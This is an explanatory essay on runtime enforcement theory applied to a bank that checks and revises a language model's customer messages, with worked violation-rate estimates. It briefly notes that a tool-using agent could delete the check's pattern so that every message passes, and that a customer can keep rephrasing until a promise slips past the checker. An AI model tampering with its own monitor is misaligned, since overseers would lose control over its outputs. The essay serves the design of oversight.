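A later edit can cause a violation even when each edit is correct by itself. *Verifying Policy Enforcers* (Riganelli, Micucci and colleagues, 2017) describes two small programs that correct the behaviour of Android apps. When an app stops, one makes it release the phone's media player, and the other makes it stop playback. Each works alone, but if the release happens first, stopping playback causes an error because the app no longer holds the player. The bank would have the same problem if one fixed edit appended the disclosure and another cut the message to 50 words. If the cut comes last, it can remove part of the disclosure, and if it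 comes first, the disclosure can push the message over the limit. Running K after both edits catches either fault.

Covering every exit is hard because someone has to find them all. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. Code can enforce this rule only if its author has identified every way the program can send a message, including obscure ones. At the bank, the exits include the replies that staff write by hand for unresolved cases. The guarantee covers these replies only if they also go through K.

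Formal models of monitoring differ on what happens when the monitor has no instruction for an action. In *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018), the monitor fails open, meaning it lets the action through and stops intervening from then on. The simplest monitor in *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) halts the program instead.

If the model can act through tools, the bank also has to prevent it from changing the check. An agent that can edit the file containing PROMISE could delete the pattern, and every message would then pass the check for rule A. Schneider therefore requires that the monitored program be unable to change the monitor's code or data.

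### Monitors that stop and monitors that edit

These conditions come from the theory of *runtime enforcement*, in which a monitor watches a running program and intervenes before the program breaks a policy. Schneider studied monitors whose only power is to stop the program, and proved that they can enforce only *safety properties*. Write P(x) for "the sequence of actions x obeys the policy". A policy of this kind judges each run by itself and meets two further requirements:

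- If P(x) is false, then P(xy) is false for every continuation y.
- Every run that breaks the policy has already broken it after a finite number of steps.

"Never promise a return" is a safety property, because nothing the bank sends later undoes a promise. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is not one, because a customer still waiting might get an answer tomorrow, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Schneider makes the same point about a seller whose customer has paid. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver.

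He also considered a monitor that, much like the repair loop, notifies the program of the violation and lets it try a different step. Allowing this as an alternative to stopping does not change which policies a monitor can enforce, but requiring it in every case would leave fewer enforceable policies, because sometimes no acceptable next step exists. For example, when the bank's disclosure grew to 60 words and the limit stayed at 50, a loop that could only ask for revisions, and never stop, would have had no way to comply.

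Ligatti and colleagues gave monitors more powers. A *suppression automaton* can drop individual actions, an *insertion automaton* can add actions, and an *edit automaton* can do both. SOCpilot's verifier works like an edit automaton because it inserts steps and removes actions. The bank's loop does too, since it suppresses a failing draft and inserts a revision or the fallback in its place.

They set two standards for such a monitor. *Soundness* means that everything it outputs obeys the policy. *Transparency* means that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the policy. A monitor that is sound but perhaps not transparent provides *conservative enforcement*. They say this is often useless in practice, because a monitor can achieve it by always producing the same output or none. The bank's guarantee is of this kind, since every message would still pass K if the bank sent the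 template to every customer, whatever the question.

The loop in fact does better than that, but how much better depends on whether K or the written rule is the policy:

| | Policy: "passes K" | Policy: written rule A |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Holds, by the proof above | Fails whenever K misses a promise |
| Transparency | Holds, because the bank sends a passing draft unchanged | Can fail whenever K raises a false alarm |

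"Can fail" in the last cell depends on how strictly the bank interprets transparency. Ligatti and colleagues define *precise* enforcement, which must output a valid run unchanged, action by action, and *effective* enforcement, which may output an equivalent run. Suppose K wrongly fails "Returns are not guaranteed". Any revision violates the precise standard, because the draft was valid and the customer receives different text. If the model writes "Returns can fall", the bank could argue that this is close enough in meaning to meet the effective standard. If the model writes "This fund has steady returns", or the customer gets the template, the output meets neither standard.

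For a program that can take any actions in any order, Ligatti and colleagues prove that a monitor that can insert or suppress actions enforces exactly the same policies under the precise standard as one that can only stop the program. This is because a monitor that edits an unfinished run may be changing one that would have turned out valid. Editing still helps the bank by getting more customers an answer.

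The bank could make the loop sound for rule A itself by using a stricter check. Schneider points out that a mechanism that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the original one, but blocks some runs that comply with the original. For instance, the check could pass only messages built from sentences that the bank's lawyers have approved. If no combination of those sentences promises a return, the check has no misses. It would also reject any message containing an honest sentence that isn't on the list, and answering most customers' questions would require such a sentence.

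### Rules about a whole conversation

Suppose the bank adds rule F, which allows at most one sales offer per conversation. The message "Ask us about our bond fund", followed by the disclosure, complies with F the first time the bank sends it in a conversation and breaks F the second time. As with personal advice, a check that receives only the message gets one of the two cases wrong.

The check needs the earlier messages as well:

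```
def check_F(sent, text):
    return sum(is_offer(m) for m in sent + [text]) <= 1
```

Here `sent` is the list of messages the bank has already sent in the conversation, and `is_offer` is further code that recognises an offer, probably with a pattern. Schneider's monitors store the history more compactly. The one for his file rule has only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks all sending in the second.

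The release guarantee extends to conversations by induction. An empty conversation passes. If the conversation so far passes, the bank adds the model's message only when the longer conversation also passes, and otherwise adds the fallback. The induction therefore requires that adding the fallback to any passing conversation produces another passing conversation. The template meets this requirement for F because it contains no offer, but it would not for a rule against sending the same message twice, since using it a second time would break the rule.

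A monitor also can't take back what has already been sent. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, sort actions by what a monitor can do about them. It can both insert and suppress some actions, only insert or only suppress others, and only observe the rest. The bank can suppress its own drafts and insert approved texts, but it can only observe what the customer writes. In the earlier example, the bank wrote that the fund pays 5%, the customer asked whether that was certain, and the model drafted "Yes, completely." Suppressing that draft is enough. But if the customer writes "I'll take it that the 5% is guaranteed unless you tell me otherwise", silence may count as a promise, so the bank has to insert a correction.

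Some rules can't be checked even with a complete record of the conversation. Compliance with "A customer's surname must not affect the advice she gets" depends on what the model would have written to the same customer under another name, which the record doesn't contain. Schneider excludes such policies from what a monitor can enforce because checking them requires comparing several possible runs. The bank can test this rule before launch by sending the model pairs of questions that differ only in the surname, but the results are evidence about the model and don't guarantee that any particular message complies.

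### A sound checker and an unreliable generator

The best-known case of a reliable checker paired with an unreliable model comes from planning research. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues propose a loop in which a language model suggests a plan, several critics test it, and the model tries again using their criticism. For formal planning problems, the main critic can be VAL, a program that tests a plan against an exact description of the possible actions and their effects.

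In Blocks World, where a plan has to rearrange stacks of blocks, GPT-4 alone produced a correct plan for about 34% of problems. With feedback from VAL, this rose to 82% within 15 rounds. The starting figure of 12% that Handschuh and colleagues cite is GPT-4's average over a whole suite of planning problems, so using it as the baseline overstates the gain in Blocks World.

In Logistics, another standard domain, the loop reached 70%. In a version of Blocks World with misleading names for the actions and objects, it reached only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan. But every plan the loop returned in all three domains was correct according to VAL. Kambhampati and colleagues explain that the loop's soundness comes from the critics, while its *completeness*, the ability to find a solution whenever one exists, depends on the model. Likewise, if the bank's loop uses a poor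 model, more customers receive the template, but none receive a text that fails K.

The loop loses this protection if the model does the checking. Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4 did worse at graph colouring, where neighbouring points must get different colours, when it criticised its own answers than when it simply gave its first one. It failed to recognise correct colourings, kept revising them and ended with wrong ones. Their framework lets a language model judge style, but the guarantee covers only what the hard critics test. The bank can likewise have a model judge rule D and treat any violation it finds as an additional reason to withhold a message.

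*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro outperforms the winners of the most recent International Planning Competition on the competition's standard problem descriptions. The researchers still checked every plan with VAL, because a model that is usually right can still produce an invalid plan of several hundred steps.

Unlike K, VAL has an exact test, because the formal description is itself the planning problem. If someone then runs the plan on a real robot, the description may not match reality, since it might omit that one block is too heavy to lift. Rule A has this possible mismatch from the start.

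### From passing the check to obeying the rule

Formal methods can rule out mistakes in turning a logical formula into code. Aceto and colleagues generate a monitor automatically from a formula and prove that the monitor enforces it. Someone still has to write a formula that means what the policy means. Schneider suggests looking for mismatches between the policy and its formal version by deriving consequences from the formal version, trying it on particular scenarios or building a prototype. These checks can reveal errors, but they can't show that none remain.

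The bank therefore needs to know how many violations get through. Suppose the model writes 10,000 drafts, of which 1,000 break rule A. The check catches 800 of these and misses 200. It also wrongly flags 200 drafts that comply with the rule, so it flags 1,000 in all. After revision, 900 of the flagged drafts pass the check, but 45 of those still contain a promise. The bank withholds the 100 that fail.

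| | Texts | Break rule A | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed as first drafts | 9,000 | 200 | 2.2% |
| Passed after revision | 900 | 45 | 5.0% |
| Released in total | 9,900 | 245 | 2.5% |

The check's own log reports no violations among the 9,900. The guarantee has held perfectly, and 245 customers have a promise from the bank.

The loop still helped a lot, since 10% of the drafts broke the rule. Without the revision step, the bank would have released only the 9,000 texts in the first row, with a slightly lower violation rate of 2.2%. Revision added 855 compliant texts and 45 that broke the rule.

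The general formula uses five quantities:

- v is the share of drafts that break the rule (here 10%).
- r is the check's recall (80%).
- f is the share of compliant drafts that the check fails (200 of 9,000, or 2.2%).
- s is the share of flagged drafts that pass after revision (90%).
- e is the share of those that still break the rule (5%).

The share of drafts that the check flags is

F = vr + (1 − v)f

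and the residual violation rate is

(v(1 − r) + F × s × e) / (1 − F(1 − s))

The numerator adds the missed drafts to the bad revisions. The denominator excludes withheld texts and any templates the bank sends in their place. With the numbers above, F is 0.10 and the rate is (0.02 + 0.0045)/0.99, or 2.5%.

Changing one quantity at a time shows where an improvement would help most:

| Change | Residual violation rate |
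|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Revision never leaves a promise in the text (e = 0) | 2.0% |
| The check catches 90% of violations (r = 0.9) | 1.5% |
| The model breaks the rule half as often (v = 0.05) | 1.3% |

Even a perfect reviser makes only a modest difference, because most of the violations never reach it. The table treats the quantities as independent, but they aren't fully independent. A check with better recall would also catch more of the bad revisions, so e would fall and the third row would improve further. A larger retry budget would raise s, but it would probably also raise e, because retries select for texts with violations that the check misses.

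The bank has no check for rule D, so r and f are zero and the formula reduces to v, the model's own violation rate.

### Estimating the true rate

The bank can't evaluate the formula from its logs, because r and e depend on violations that the check recorded as passes. It needs people to read a random sample of the released messages, including those the check never flagged.

If staff read 400 random messages from the example, they can expect to find about ten violations. Finding ten gives an estimated violation rate of 2.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 5%.

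Often the sample will contain no violations at all. That doesn't show that the rate is zero, but it does put a limit on it. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random messages are all compliant is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean sample at least 5% of the time is the p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Solving this gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

| Messages read, with no violation found | Upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence |
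|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

A small sample with no violations is weak evidence that violations are rare. At the 2.5% rate from the example, nearly half of all samples of 30 messages would contain none. If staff read 300 messages and find no violations, the upper limit on the rate is about 1%, and finding one violation raises it to about 1.6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, staff would have to read 3,000 messages without finding a violation, which takes 50 hours at a minute per message. Even then, a bank that sends 10,000 messages a day could be sending up to ten violations a day.

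The 3/n limit holds only if the readers recognise every violation they see. If they notice only 80%, the chance of finding one in any message falls from p to 0.8p, and the limit becomes 3/(0.8n), or 1.25% for 300 messages. The readers should not know whether the check flagged a message, since they might read less carefully if they see that it passed. The bank can roughly estimate how much each reader overlooks by having two people read some of the same messages.

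The bank may also want to read more of the revised messages, which break the rule more often. Suppose staff read 200 unflagged messages and find four violations, and read 200 revised ones and find ten. Pooling them gives 14 of 400, or 3.5%, which is too high because revised messages are half of the sample but only an eleventh of what the bank sends. Weighting each group by its size gives

(9,000 × 2% + 900 × 5%) / 9,900 = 2.3%

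For rule F, the staff have to sample and read whole conversations, because a single message can't show whether it was the second offer.

These figures describe only the messages the bank sent while it was sampling. If the bank changes the model, the prompt or the policy, the old sample no longer supports the estimate. The rate is also an average over ordinary customers. A customer who wants a written promise can keep rephrasing her request until the model produces one that K misses, and her chance of succeeding may be far above 2.5%. The guarantee about K also covers her messages, so any promise she gets will have passed every check.
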